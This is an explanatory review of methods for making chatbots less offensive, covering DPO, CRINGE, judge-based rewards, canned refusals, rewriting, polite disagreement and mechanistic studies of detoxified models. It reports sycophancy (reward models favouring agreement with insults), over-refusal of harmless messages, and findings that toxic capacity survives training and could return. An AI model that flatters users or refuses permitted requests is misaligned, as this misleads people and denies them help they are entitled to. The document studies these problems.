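$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(r^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(r^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r^l \mid c)}\right)$$

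Suppose the chosen reply to the insult to Milltown is "That's unfair", with a reference probability of 0.02, and the rejected one is "Yeah, you're right", with 0.04. Before training, the chatbot is identical to the reference model, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the first probability to 0.04 and cuts the second to 0.01, their ratios to the reference probabilities are 2 and 0.25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.59. Each training step also has a weight that shrinks as the chosen reply's ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model degenerate.

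The formula compares the ratios, so the chosen reply doesn't have to become more likely. If "That's unfair" fell from 0.02 to 0.01 and "Yeah, you're right" fell from 0.04 to 0.0025, the ratios would be 0.5 and 0.0625, and the loss would again be 0.59. Both replies would be less likely, and the loss doesn't control which other replies become more likely instead.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that two models became less safe after DPO training meant to make them refuse harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the chosen and the rejected reply were refusals, and as training lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, the chosen one became less likely too. In a smaller experiment, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of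 "Yes". Pairs for detoxification should therefore contrast an offensive reply with a clearly inoffensive one, not with another version of the same reply.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on 170,000 public conversations with an assistant, which Anthropic had gathered to train helpful and harmless behaviour. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the ones that people had chosen. But GPT-4 judged the replies and was instructed to pick the more helpful one, so the result doesn't show whether DPO makes a chatbot less offensive.

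Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, adapted CRINGE to pairs. Their method applies the CRINGE penalty to the rejected reply and ordinary training to the chosen one, then multiplies the total by a gate:

$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\right), \qquad M = \log p_\theta(r^w \mid c) - \log p_\theta(r^l \mid c)$$

The margin $M$ is large when the model already gives the chosen reply a much higher probability than the rejected one, and the gate is then close to 0. With $b = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, for example, the gate is 0.88 when the two replies are equally likely and 0.05 when the margin is 5. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Unlike DPO, the method uses no reference model and directly raises the chosen reply's probability.

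Xu and colleagues tested pairwise CRINGE on AlpacaFarm, a test of general instruction following, but did not test toxicity. After one round of training, its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 52.0% of the time, compared with 50.2% for DPO. A second round, on newly generated replies, raised these win rates to 54.7% and 53.6%. Training on the model's own recent output thus helped more than changing the loss from DPO to pairwise CRINGE. CRINGE without pairs had a win rate of 47.7%.

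### How current assistants learn harmlessness

Developers still train models to be harmless mainly with demonstrations and human feedback, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The main changes since CRINGE and LOT are the source of the examples and what the objective rewards. The earlier methods started from fixed collections of human text labeled good or bad. In newer training, the model writes its own replies and a judge, often another language model, scores each one against a written policy. CRINGE's second round was a simple form of this, with a classifier as the judge.

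*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages in OpenAI's training of GPT-5. In the first, a model given the safety policy writes its reasoning and an answer, and a judge removes unsafe answers. The chatbot then learns to produce the remaining answers without the policy in its input. It learns to answer directly, to give limited help, or to decline and suggest an alternative.

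In the second stage, the chatbot writes replies and receives a reward for each:

$$\text{reward} = h \times s$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 for a reply that fully follows the policy and 0 for a severe violation. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it declines but offers something useful. The table uses invented scores for three replies to the remark about Milltown:

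| Reply | $h$ | $s$ | $h \times s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yeah, you're right" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "I can't discuss that" | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| "That's unfair, but I can explain the timetable" | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

If the reward were the average of the two scores, agreeing with the insult would earn 0.40, more than half of the 0.60 for a refusal. Multiplying the scores prevents an offensive reply from earning a high reward by being helpful. It also gives a bare refusal a low reward, whereas a toxicity classifier would rate it as highly as the third reply.

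The two judges read the user's message as well as the reply, so they could in principle detect offence that depends on context. This approach also avoids He and Glass's problem with "i" and "you", because no one has to identify the bad words. The chatbot can learn from the scores which kinds of reply do well.

Yuan and colleagues compared this method with otherwise identical training that rewarded correct refusals. The new method was safer on ambiguous requests, about equally safe on openly malicious ones, and more helpful. The roughly 9,000 test prompts from ChatGPT users included hate speech, but more than half concerned illicit activities, so the comparison is better evidence about dangerous information than about insults.

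*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) uses a safety judge's uncertainty as part of the reward. The judge is asked whether a reply is harmful, and the method divides the probability that its next token is "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If these probabilities are 0.03 and 0.57, the estimated chance of harm is $0.03/0.60$, or 5%. Lowering the estimate from 60% to 40% improves the reward, and lowering it from 40% to 5% improves it again, although a yes-or-no verdict would change only in the first case.

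One version adds a helpfulness score from 0 to 4. One of the judges is told that a refusal is not harmful, so a chatbot trained only on that judge's verdict could get the highest score by refusing everything. The helpfulness score is an imperfect safeguard against this, since it ranked the preferred reply higher in 77% of 300 pairs with known preferences.

*RUBAS* (2026) trains agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, and gives each training case its own scoring guide. The model makes eight attempts at a case, and training compares their scores. If most attempts score 0.2 and one scores 0.9, the better attempt becomes more likely and the others less likely. The weaker attempts serve as negative examples, and because the current model produces them, they change as it improves. The 2,353 cases include 235 ambiguous and 118 harmless ones, to keep the model from refusing too much.

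A judge that reads the context still has to penalize agreement with an insult, and human feedback may train it to do the opposite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists sycophancy, the tendency to pander to the user, among known problems with RLHF. People who insult Milltown may well rate a chatbot higher if it agrees with them. A reward model trained on such ratings can give "Yeah, you're right" a high reward in the very context that makes it offensive.

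## What the chatbot should say instead

Making an offensive reply less likely doesn't determine what the chatbot should write in its place. Suppose a user writes that people from Milltown are too stupid to read a timetable. The chatbot can avoid both insulting anyone and agreeing with the insult in at least five ways:

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss that." |
| Change of subject | "Do you want to talk about something else? How about gardening?" |
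| Neutral answer | "The weekend times are on the back." |
| Rewritten answer | "It's easy to miss the weekend times." (draft: "Those idiots always miss the weekend times.") |
| Polite disagreement | "That's unfair, the new layout confuses everyone. Did something go wrong at the stop?" |

All five replies pass both of Qian and Yan's tests because none is offensive in itself and none supports the insult, so a developer can't use toxicity and stance scores to choose between them. But only three of the replies deal with the timetable, and only the last one objects to the insult.

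### Refusing or changing the subject

Developers can write refusals and changes of subject in advance, which makes them the easiest replies to build. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) tested such canned replies in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*. They asked crowdworkers to goad various chatbots into unsafe replies during 14-turn conversations. The workers labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. Workers got more unsafe replies when the instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing.

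The resulting dataset, BAD, has 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. Annotators found about 40% of the messages offensive, and the chatbots had written a third of those. The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of the offensive messages and 12.9% of the safe ones.

Xu and colleagues compared two canned replies. One apologises for not knowing what to say and thanks the user for sharing. The other proposes a new topic, which the program picks at random from a list of 1,087. When a user made fun of old people, BlenderBot agreed that they were gross, while a version that used the second reply offered to talk about the musician Gary Numan.

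A two-stage system uses a classifier to check the user's message and the chatbot's draft, and sends a canned reply if either is flagged. "Baked-in" training instead uses the classifier only to prepare the training data. If the classifier flags a message or its reply, the canned reply becomes the training target. This keeps the hostile message, which filtering would delete along with the reply, so the model can learn how to respond to it.

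People judged the chatbots' replies to 180 difficult conversations and rated 55% of the original BlenderBot's replies safe, compared with 78.3% after baked-in training and 94.4% for a two-stage system whose classifier was trained on BAD. Some of the remaining failures were replies to questions that looked harmless. When asked about its least favourite country, the two-stage system replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

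To measure how much each reply reduced engagement, Xu and colleagues showed people pairs of conversations and asked which chatbot they would prefer for a long chat. People preferred the original BlenderBot to a version trained on the apologetic reply by 60% to 40%. They also preferred it to the version trained to change the subject, by 54% to 46%, but that difference could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that changing the subject is the more engaging reply.

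But these were friendly conversations, and the version trained to change the subject did so in 0.0% of its replies. The result therefore shows only that the training did little harm to ordinary chat, not how users feel when a chatbot changes the subject.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Healing Unsafe Dialogue Responses with Weak Supervision Signals*, tested canned replies on a dataset where the chatbot would need them more often. Replacing flagged replies with a template cut BlenderBot's engagement score from 65.7 to between 41 and 45, depending on the classifier. Their own method, TEMP, replaces a flagged reply with one modelled on common replies to similar messages. It kept the score at about 68 but improved safety less, raising the share of safe replies from 54.8% to at most 59.9%, compared with about 64% for the templates. For DialoGPT, however, TEMP did better than the templates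 on both measures.

TEMP relies on unsafe replies to similar messages being rare. This assumption is reasonable for open insults but doubtful for contextual offence, since Reddit users agreed with about 42% of the offensive comments in ToxiChat. The most common kind of reply to the remark about Milltown might well be agreement, such as "Yeah, you're right".

Models can also learn to give canned replies to messages that don't need them. The BlenderBot trained to change the subject did so after 1.8% of messages from a set of friendly conversations, but after 95.8% of Reddit comments. Many of those comments were probably harmless, since Xu and colleagues' filter had removed only about 30% of a similar Reddit collection because the message or its reply was unsafe.

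### Harder messages for the same training

A chatbot can learn when to use a canned reply only from the messages in its training data, and people write provocative messages slowly. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, automated the job by training a chatbot backwards. Their model receives a reply $r$ and learns to write a context $c$ of $N$ tokens that could have led to it:

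$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(c_t \mid r, c_{<t})$$

Given "They can't tie their shoes either", such a model might produce the remark about Milltown. To test a generated message, the researchers collected ten replies to it from each of three chatbots. They kept the message if classifiers rated at least half of each chatbot's replies unsafe. This process expanded 14,302 suitable messages from BAD into a dataset of 122,692 messages, called BAD+, with at least 3,000 in each of 12 categories.

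The most useful test messages look mild but still provoke offensive replies, because a classifier is likely to miss them. To generate more of these messages, the method lowers the probability of tokens that are likely under a second model that writes toxic messages, and raises the probability of tokens that are more likely with the given reply than without it. These changes reduced the messages' average toxicity score from 0.44 to 0.37 and increased the share of replies that were unsafe from 63% to 72%. They also made the messages less fluent, raising perplexity from 26 to 43.

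The researchers then fine-tuned DialoGPT to answer such messages with the same kind of change of subject that Xu and colleagues had used. They mixed in ordinary conversations to preserve its normal behaviour. In the table, a message is hard if it provoked unsafe replies at least half the time and easy otherwise:

| Training messages | Unsafe replies to hard messages | Unsafe replies to easy messages |
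|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 25.0% |
| Easy | 28.2% | 13.1% |
| Hard | 21.3% | 13.5% |

Most of the improvement came simply from learning the canned reply. Training on hard messages instead of easy ones further improved replies to hard messages, but not to easy ones. Training on BAD+ also worked better than training on the same number of examples from BAD, especially in categories that BAD barely covered, such as medical questions.

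Only automatic classifiers scored these replies. In a manual check of 100 exchanges, their safety labels were right 86% of the time, so errors could explain much of the remaining 13% to 21%. The new DialoGPT still answers the insult about Milltown by offering to discuss something unrelated. The figures don't measure how often it also changes the subject when someone complains about a bus, because the test messages all came from attempts to provoke a chatbot.

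### Rewriting the chatbot's draft

Often only a few words of a draft are offensive, and the rest is worth keeping. *SAFECONV* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who wants to punch Bill for eating a doughnut. The chatbot's draft calls the user a fool and adds that something so trivial isn't worth a fight. A canned reply would replace the whole draft with an offer to talk about cats. The rewritten reply instead calls the user too impulsive and keeps the advice.

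To train a model to do this, the researchers collected 160,000 exchanges from the Chinese social network Weibo. Three annotators marked the unsafe words in each exchange and wrote safe alternatives to the 26,847 unsafe replies. For a contextual offence, they usually marked a whole clause, because no single word is offensive. In one exchange, a user doubts the chatbot's intelligence and it replies, "That's right." The annotators changed this reply to "You may have some misunderstandings."

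The data supports three models: a checker that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, a tagger that marks the unsafe words, and a rewriter that produces a new reply from the user's message and the draft. The tagger is the weakest, with an F1 of 0.563, but its marks are still informative. When the researchers hid the marked words, the checker reclassified as safe 85.8% of the replies it had flagged.

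Rewriting the flagged replies of four Chinese chatbots reduced the number of unsafe replies by 60% to 68%, according to the checker. Training the rewriter further, with the checker's verdict as a reward, raised the reduction to between 80% and 86%. For one chatbot, giving the rewriter the user's message as well as the draft reply lowered the number of replies that remained unsafe from 235 to 156.

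Five people rated a sample of 100 replies and found 92.6% of the drafts unsafe, compared with 36.5% of the first rewriter's versions and 9.7% of the further-trained rewriter's. Zhang and colleagues think these ratings confirm the checker's judgments. But they also describe the sample as replies that the rewriter had made safe. If that description covers the replies rated for safety, the checker had passed many that people still found unsafe.

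Quality ratings barely changed. On a scale of 1 to 5, coherence with the conversation went from 2.27 for the drafts to 2.29 after rewriting and 2.39 after the further training. Rewriting didn't make the replies less relevant, but the drafts were not very relevant to begin with.

The rewriter typically fails by copying the draft unchanged or deleting too little. For example, it turned "He is such a stupid person" into "He is such a person", which is still irritating. Deletion works even less well when the draft agrees with an offensive remark. Removing the unsafe words from "Yeah, you're right" leaves nothing, so the rewriter has to generate a new reply about Milltown.

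### Learning to disagree politely

A model can learn to object to insults only if its training data contains objections, and these are scarce. Baheti and colleagues left disagreement out of their training because they found too few clear examples. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports that other large collections of conversations are mostly agreeable in tone, which may help explain why BlenderBot agreed so readily with offensive comments.

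They built a dataset of 58,137 conversations to fill this gap. GPT-3 played a speaker who says something unethical, rude or dangerous, so that nobody had to write such messages from scratch. Crowdworkers wrote the replies. For each reply, a worker chose or wrote a "rule of thumb", a short statement of a social norm, and then tried to guide GPT-3's speaker towards it. For the remark about Milltown, the rule might be "It's wrong to call a whole town stupid."

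Kim and colleagues asked for replies that the other person might accept. They used research in psychology and communication to recommend asking a question before objecting, showing empathy, and suggesting a better course instead of only criticising. Other workers then checked for incoherent or harsh replies, and the researchers had 13.9% of the conversations redone after the first check.

The labels in ProsocialDialog describe what the chatbot should do next, not whether the topic is sensitive. "Casual" means the chatbot should converse normally, "needs caution" means it should reply carefully, and "needs intervention" means a human should help, as in a medical emergency. A user can therefore mention being gay, for example, without the message being labeled unsafe.

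Kim and colleagues trained one model, Canary, to produce a label and a rule of thumb for each context, and another, Prost, to write the reply. Separating the two models lets a developer update the rules without retraining the chatbot. Kim and colleagues report that Prost's replies were more socially acceptable than those of other models, and that Canary's rules also improved the replies of general language models.

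In some conversations the problematic speaker accepts the criticism and promises to behave better. But GPT-3 writes that speaker's lines, so these endings don't show that polite disagreement changes people's minds. Kim and colleagues warn that the rules, which come from crowdworkers, may favour majority opinions over those of marginalised groups.

*Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses the same conversations without training the model on them. When a message arrives, the system finds up to ten similar conversations in ProsocialDialog and places them before the message. The language model then tends to continue in the same style. After the remark about Milltown, the system might retrieve conversations in which someone calmly objects to an insult about another town. If users discover a new way to provoke the chatbot,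 the developer can add a few suitable examples the same day.

Models of every size tested gave more safe replies when they were shown more examples. On messages from ProsocialDialog, examples similar to the message worked better than random ones, but random ones also helped, so part of the benefit must come from showing the model a polite style, whatever the topic.

People compared replies from OPT-30B, an open language model, with and without ten retrieved examples. The percentages show how often they preferred each version, and the rest were ties:

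| Test messages | Version | More prosocial | More engaging | More coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsocialDialog | plain | 8.7% | 45.8% | 14.2% |
| ProsocialDialog | with examples | 71.1% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| DiaSafety | plain | 14.4% | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| DiaSafety | with examples | 56.7% | 54.2% | 50.2% |

In their abstract, Meade and colleagues state that the method doesn't make replies less engaging. That holds for DiaSafety, Sun and colleagues' collection of messages that provoke unsafe replies, but on ProsocialDialog people found the plain model more engaging, possibly because a chatbot that plays along with a bad idea is more fun to read than one that objects. The examples also made replies longer and more alike, but people still judged them more coherent on both sets, so objecting to a message doesn't have to make a reply less relevant.

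### Answering a cleaned version of the message

CMD changes the text the model responds to. Tang and colleagues observed that models write less toxic text after a less toxic prompt, so they wanted the model to clean the prompt before continuing it. Ordinary models could not do this on request. Even with worked examples, the three tested models found at most 13.1% of the toxic segments. Tang and colleagues therefore used other tools to build training data in three steps.

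A detector scores each short segment of the prompt for toxicity and masks those that score at least 0.3. Another model then fills the gaps with harmless words of similar meaning. The program tries up to five times and discards the example if the text remains toxic or differs too much from the original. The language model then writes several continuations of the cleaned prompt. The one that Perspective rates least toxic becomes the target, and the toxic ones become negative examples.

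Each training text contains the original prompt, the masked version, the cleaned version and the continuation, in that order. The model learns to write the steps itself, so it no longer needs the detector. For the insult about Milltown, it might write "People from Milltown [mask] read a timetable", then "People from Milltown find it hard to read a timetable", and then a continuation of that sentence.

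The usual language-modelling loss teaches the model these steps. Because a clean prompt can still lead to toxic text, Tang and colleagues add a contrastive loss over the candidate continuations:

$$\ell_{cl} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_h, z_{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{i} \exp(\cos(z_h, z_{i})/\tau)}, \qquad \ell_{total} = \ell_{ce} + \alpha\,\ell_{cl}$$

Here $z_h$ is the vector for the model's own output, $z_{+}$ is the vector for the least toxic candidate, and the sum runs over all the candidates. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Both $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are 1 in the experiments, and $\ell_{ce}$ is the language-modelling loss.

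If the output has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the least toxic candidate and 0.6 and 0.2 with two toxic ones, the contrastive loss is 0.86. If training changes these similarities to 0.9, 0.1 and −0.1, the loss falls to 0.60. Unlike CRINGE, which compares single tokens, this loss compares whole continuations, so it could in principle penalise a toxic meaning that no single word carries. What the model can learn still depends on how Perspective sorts the candidates.

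The test used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and drew 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. SGEAT fine-tunes the model on a detoxification dataset.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | All prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 80.5% | 25.6% | 31.1% | 41.3 |
| DExperts | 56.1% | 12.6% | 17.0% | 65.9 |
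| GeDi | 3.5% | 5.3% | 5.2% | 200.1 |
| SGEAT | 68.0% | 17.2% | 22.3% | 33.0 |
| CMD | 17.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 30.4 |

GeDi produced toxic text less often after toxic prompts, but its perplexity suggests that much of the text was unreadable. CMD best balances low toxicity with readability. It also worked on newer models, reducing LLaMA2-7B's rate of toxic text after toxic prompts from 79.0% to 6.0%. Tang and colleagues describe the test set as 90% toxic prompts, but the totals in the table fit only if 10% were toxic. The figures for all prompts therefore mostly reflect harmless ones.

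It is less clear whether CMD's text fits the prompt better. Human judges found it more coherent than DExperts' text in 43% of comparisons and less coherent in 11%, with the rest ties. On consistency with the prompt, which CMD is meant to improve, they preferred CMD's text in 37% of comparisons and DExperts' in 34%.

These were text continuations. In a conversation, the user would see the original insult, so agreeing with a cleaned version of it would still be a contextual offence. The cleaning can also be incomplete. One of Tang and colleagues' examples turns "You are the stupid one for trying" into "You are the not smart one for trying".

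A chatbot that responds only to the cleaned message loses a reason to object and may miss what the user needs. If someone writes, "My boss called me a stupid cow," the offensive words are the reason for the message. After cleaning, it might read "My boss called me a person", and a cheerful reply would seem reasonable. Tang and colleagues argue against refusal partly because it serves users badly in mediation and conflict resolution, but the exact words matter a great deal in those situations.

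CMD could probably avoid these problems, because the original message stays in the model's input while it writes the cleaned version. A developer could use the cleaned version only to find the practical question and train the model on replies that also take the original into account. In the Milltown example, such a reply could explain the timetable and call the remark unfair. Testing this would require conversations and a judge that reads the user's original message.

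### When refusal is the better answer

The strongest argument for a canned reply is that it can't introduce new errors. Every other method generates new text, which can go wrong. A rewriter may copy the insult, and a polite objection may turn into nonsense. The two-stage system's 94.4% result shows how safe canned replies can be, even when users are trying to provoke offensive replies.

Some evidence also suggests that avoiding the subject improves users' behaviour. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the BAD study, reviews experiments on how chatbots should respond to abuse. In one, declining to discuss the subject while addressing the user by name prevented repeat offences better than confronting users, empathising with them or asking why they had said it. In others, people rated chatbots that responded with empathy as more enjoyable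 than those that avoided the subject. The best response may therefore depend on whether the developer wants to stop the abuse or make users like the chatbot. Much of this research concerns abuse of the chatbot itself, so it may not apply to an insult about people in another town.

The main argument against refusal is that it often affects users who said nothing offensive. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 messages are offensive, and a classifier catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 24 offensive messages and about 48 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the refusals will be responses to harmless messages. Refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones is called *over-refusal*. Kim and colleagues warn that it can shut down conversations about race or gender. Toxicity classifiers also have known biases, which make over-refusal more likely for some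 users than others.

When the chatbot can't tell whether a message is offensive, a neutral and relevant answer is the safest choice because it does the least damage if the classifier is wrong. If the classifier flags "The new bus timetable is a mess" by mistake, a refusal doesn't help the user, a change of subject confuses them, and "That's unfair" is worse because it scolds someone who did nothing wrong. "The weekend times are on the back" is a sensible answer to the complaint, and it is still acceptable if the user has insulted Milltown. However, a user who did insult Milltown may take the chatbot's silence about the insult as agreement.

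Newer training methods try to reduce over-refusal. RUBAS does this by including harmless and ambiguous cases. Yuan and colleagues describe safe-completion training for GPT-5, which lets the model help with the acceptable part of a request and decline the rest. Most of this work concerns dangerous tasks, so the case for applying it to insults rests mainly on analogy.

The analogy works well for the remark about Milltown because the remark contains a practical problem the chatbot can help with. It works less well when the user wants only the insult. When people asked Grok for "vulgar" posts about football clubs, their requests contained no acceptable part for it to answer. Grok could have offered a factual account of the Hillsborough disaster, but it would still have had to refuse to write the abuse.

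## What detoxification changes inside a model and whether it lasts

A chatbot that has stopped writing insults may have lost the ability to write them, or it may still have the ability and rarely use it. Its toxicity score is the same in both cases. The difference matters once someone retrains or attacks the model, because a model that still has the ability can start writing insults again.

### How DPO makes a model less toxic

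Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the answer in GPT-2 Medium, a network of 24 layers. The network keeps a running vector $x$ for each token, and every layer adds something to it. Part of each layer's contribution comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The rest comes from a feed-forward block of 4,096 neurons, whose output is

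$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to $x$. The function $f$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into numbers close to zero. The neuron adds the value vector $v_i$, which makes some words more likely and others less likely.

To find the toxic value vectors, Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe, a classifier defined by a single direction in activation space. It labelled 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. One of these promotes words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting a single toxic value vector from the network's last layer lowered the average Perspective score on difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

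Next they trained the model with DPO, which learns from pairs of chosen and rejected replies. The chosen texts were GPT-2's ordinary continuations, and PPLM, steered towards toxicity, generated the rejected ones. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the parameters barely changed. Each, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version.

Tiny changes in many earlier neurons added up to an offset that moved the running vector $x$ away from the keys of the toxic neurons. Suppose a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0) and $x$ is (0.8, 0.3). The product is 0.8, and GPT-2's function $f$ turns this into an activation of 0.63. If the offset moves $x$ to (−0.1, 0.3), the activation is −0.05, and the neuron adds almost nothing even though its own numbers have not changed. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic parts of the network without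 removing them.

As a check, the researchers strengthened the keys of only seven toxic neurons in the trained model. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and perplexity stayed the same. This shows that the toxic vectors can still produce toxic text. It is weaker evidence that the offset alone had suppressed them, because strengthening a key mostly amplifies a neuron that is already active, and the same change might well make an untreated model more toxic too.

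Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the effect the toxic neurons explain. They took the original model, set the activations of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO, and left everything else alone. If quieter toxic neurons were the whole story, this would reproduce most of DPO's effect. The scores are from Detoxify:

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed |
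|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of the toxicity reduction in GPT-2 but only 2.5% in Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts across the whole network. For example, a neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity can make the output less toxic by activating more strongly. Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that contribute to the reduction into four groups, based on whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO.

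The last column is less surprising given that the four groups together contain, by definition, every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is more than half of the neurons in each model. The other neurons' contributions rose, and leaving those neurons out probably explains why the result sometimes beats DPO.

An edit that doesn't use the DPO-trained model is a better test of the account. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. The edit matched DPO's toxicity score in Llama and produced lower scores in the other three models, but the edited models' text shared fewer words with the reference texts than the DPO-trained models' text did.

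The two studies disagree about where the change happens but agree that the model keeps its capacity for toxic output. Yang and colleagues call this capacity "merely thinly masked" and suspect that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring it back. They infer this from how small and scattered the changes are.

### Cutting toxic directions out of the weights

If DPO leaves toxic neurons in place, a developer could try to remove them. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing that this isn't enough. Switching off the 500 most toxic value vectors lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. Other neurons can still make the output toxic, because a value vector that promotes harmless words when its activation is positive may promote swear words when its activation is negative.

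Their method, GLOSS, therefore removes whole directions. It works in three steps:

1. It runs 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and finds, in each layer, the main directions in which the feed-forward outputs differ.
2. It lists the words that each direction promotes most and keeps the directions with an unusually high share of words from a list of bad words.
3. It combines the remaining directions from all layers into one small set of perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_r$, the toxic subspace.

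GLOSS then changes the output weights $W$ of the feed-forward blocks:

$$W_{\text{clean}} = \Big(I - \sum_{j=1}^{r} v_j v_j^{\top}\Big) W$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Suppose the only toxic direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a neuron adds the vector (1, 1). The part of (1, 1) along the toxic direction is 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12), and subtracting it leaves (0.16, −0.12). The neuron can no longer push $x$ along the toxic direction, whether its activation is positive or negative.

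| Model | Toxicity, original | DPO | GLOSS | Perplexity, original | DPO | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.253 | 10.60 | 11.28 | 11.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.214 | 9.67 | 9.92 | 10.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.245 | 9.71 | 10.71 | 11.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.228 | 15.76 | 15.16 | 17.37 |

GLOSS left all four models less toxic than DPO did. It preserved the models' abilities better than ProFS, an earlier method that removes a separate subspace from each layer. Duan and colleagues say it does so better than other methods in general, but DPO had lower perplexity on every model and higher fluency on three of the four. Removing a random subspace of the same size didn't make Qwen3-8B less toxic and raised its perplexity to 13.83, so the choice of directions matters.

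Self-Examination, a much simpler method that has the model check its own output, did about as well as GLOSS on some models. On Qwen3-8B it scored 0.243 without changing any weights, and perplexity stayed at 10.62. The advantage of GLOSS would have to be permanence, since anyone who runs the model can skip a check. But GLOSS doesn't edit the attention heads, which also add to $x$. It also works best when it leaves the early layers unchanged, because editing them made perplexity much worse. Further training could restore the toxic directions, and the comparison with DPO measures toxicity only immediately after the edit.

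The list of bad words also limits what GLOSS can find, because a word list can't be used to detect agreement with an insult. Duan and colleagues note that another signal, such as a classifier's scores, could replace the list.

### Steering selected attention heads

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, work on the attention heads instead. Earlier steering methods chose the heads whose activations best predicted toxicity, but a head can predict toxicity without causing it. *CausalDetox* ranks heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency:

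$$\text{PNS} = P\big(\text{toxic with the feature, and not toxic without it}\big)$$

Suppose 60 of 100 texts would be toxic with a feature switched on and 20 with it switched off. If the feature never makes a text less toxic, it determines whether 40 of the texts are toxic, and the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 0.4. Nobody can observe the same text both ways, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound from ordinary data, correcting for shared influences such as topic. They don't claim this fully identifies causes.

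The method then shifts the activation $z$ of each selected head:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\, \sigma\, v$$

where $v$ is the average difference between the head's activations on non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences, $\sigma$ is the usual spread of those activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength. On the ToxiGen sentences, this reduced LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity score from 0.250 to 0.183 with almost no change in perplexity. Choosing heads by prediction accuracy gave 0.208, with perplexity up from 13.0 to 19.4. The abstract's "up to 5.34% greater toxicity reduction" is a difference of 0.0534 between two such scores.

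Stronger steering shows the cost. These results are for LLaMA-3-8B on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences with polite rewrites, and a language model rated fluency from 0 to 2:

| Heads | Strength $\alpha$ | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |

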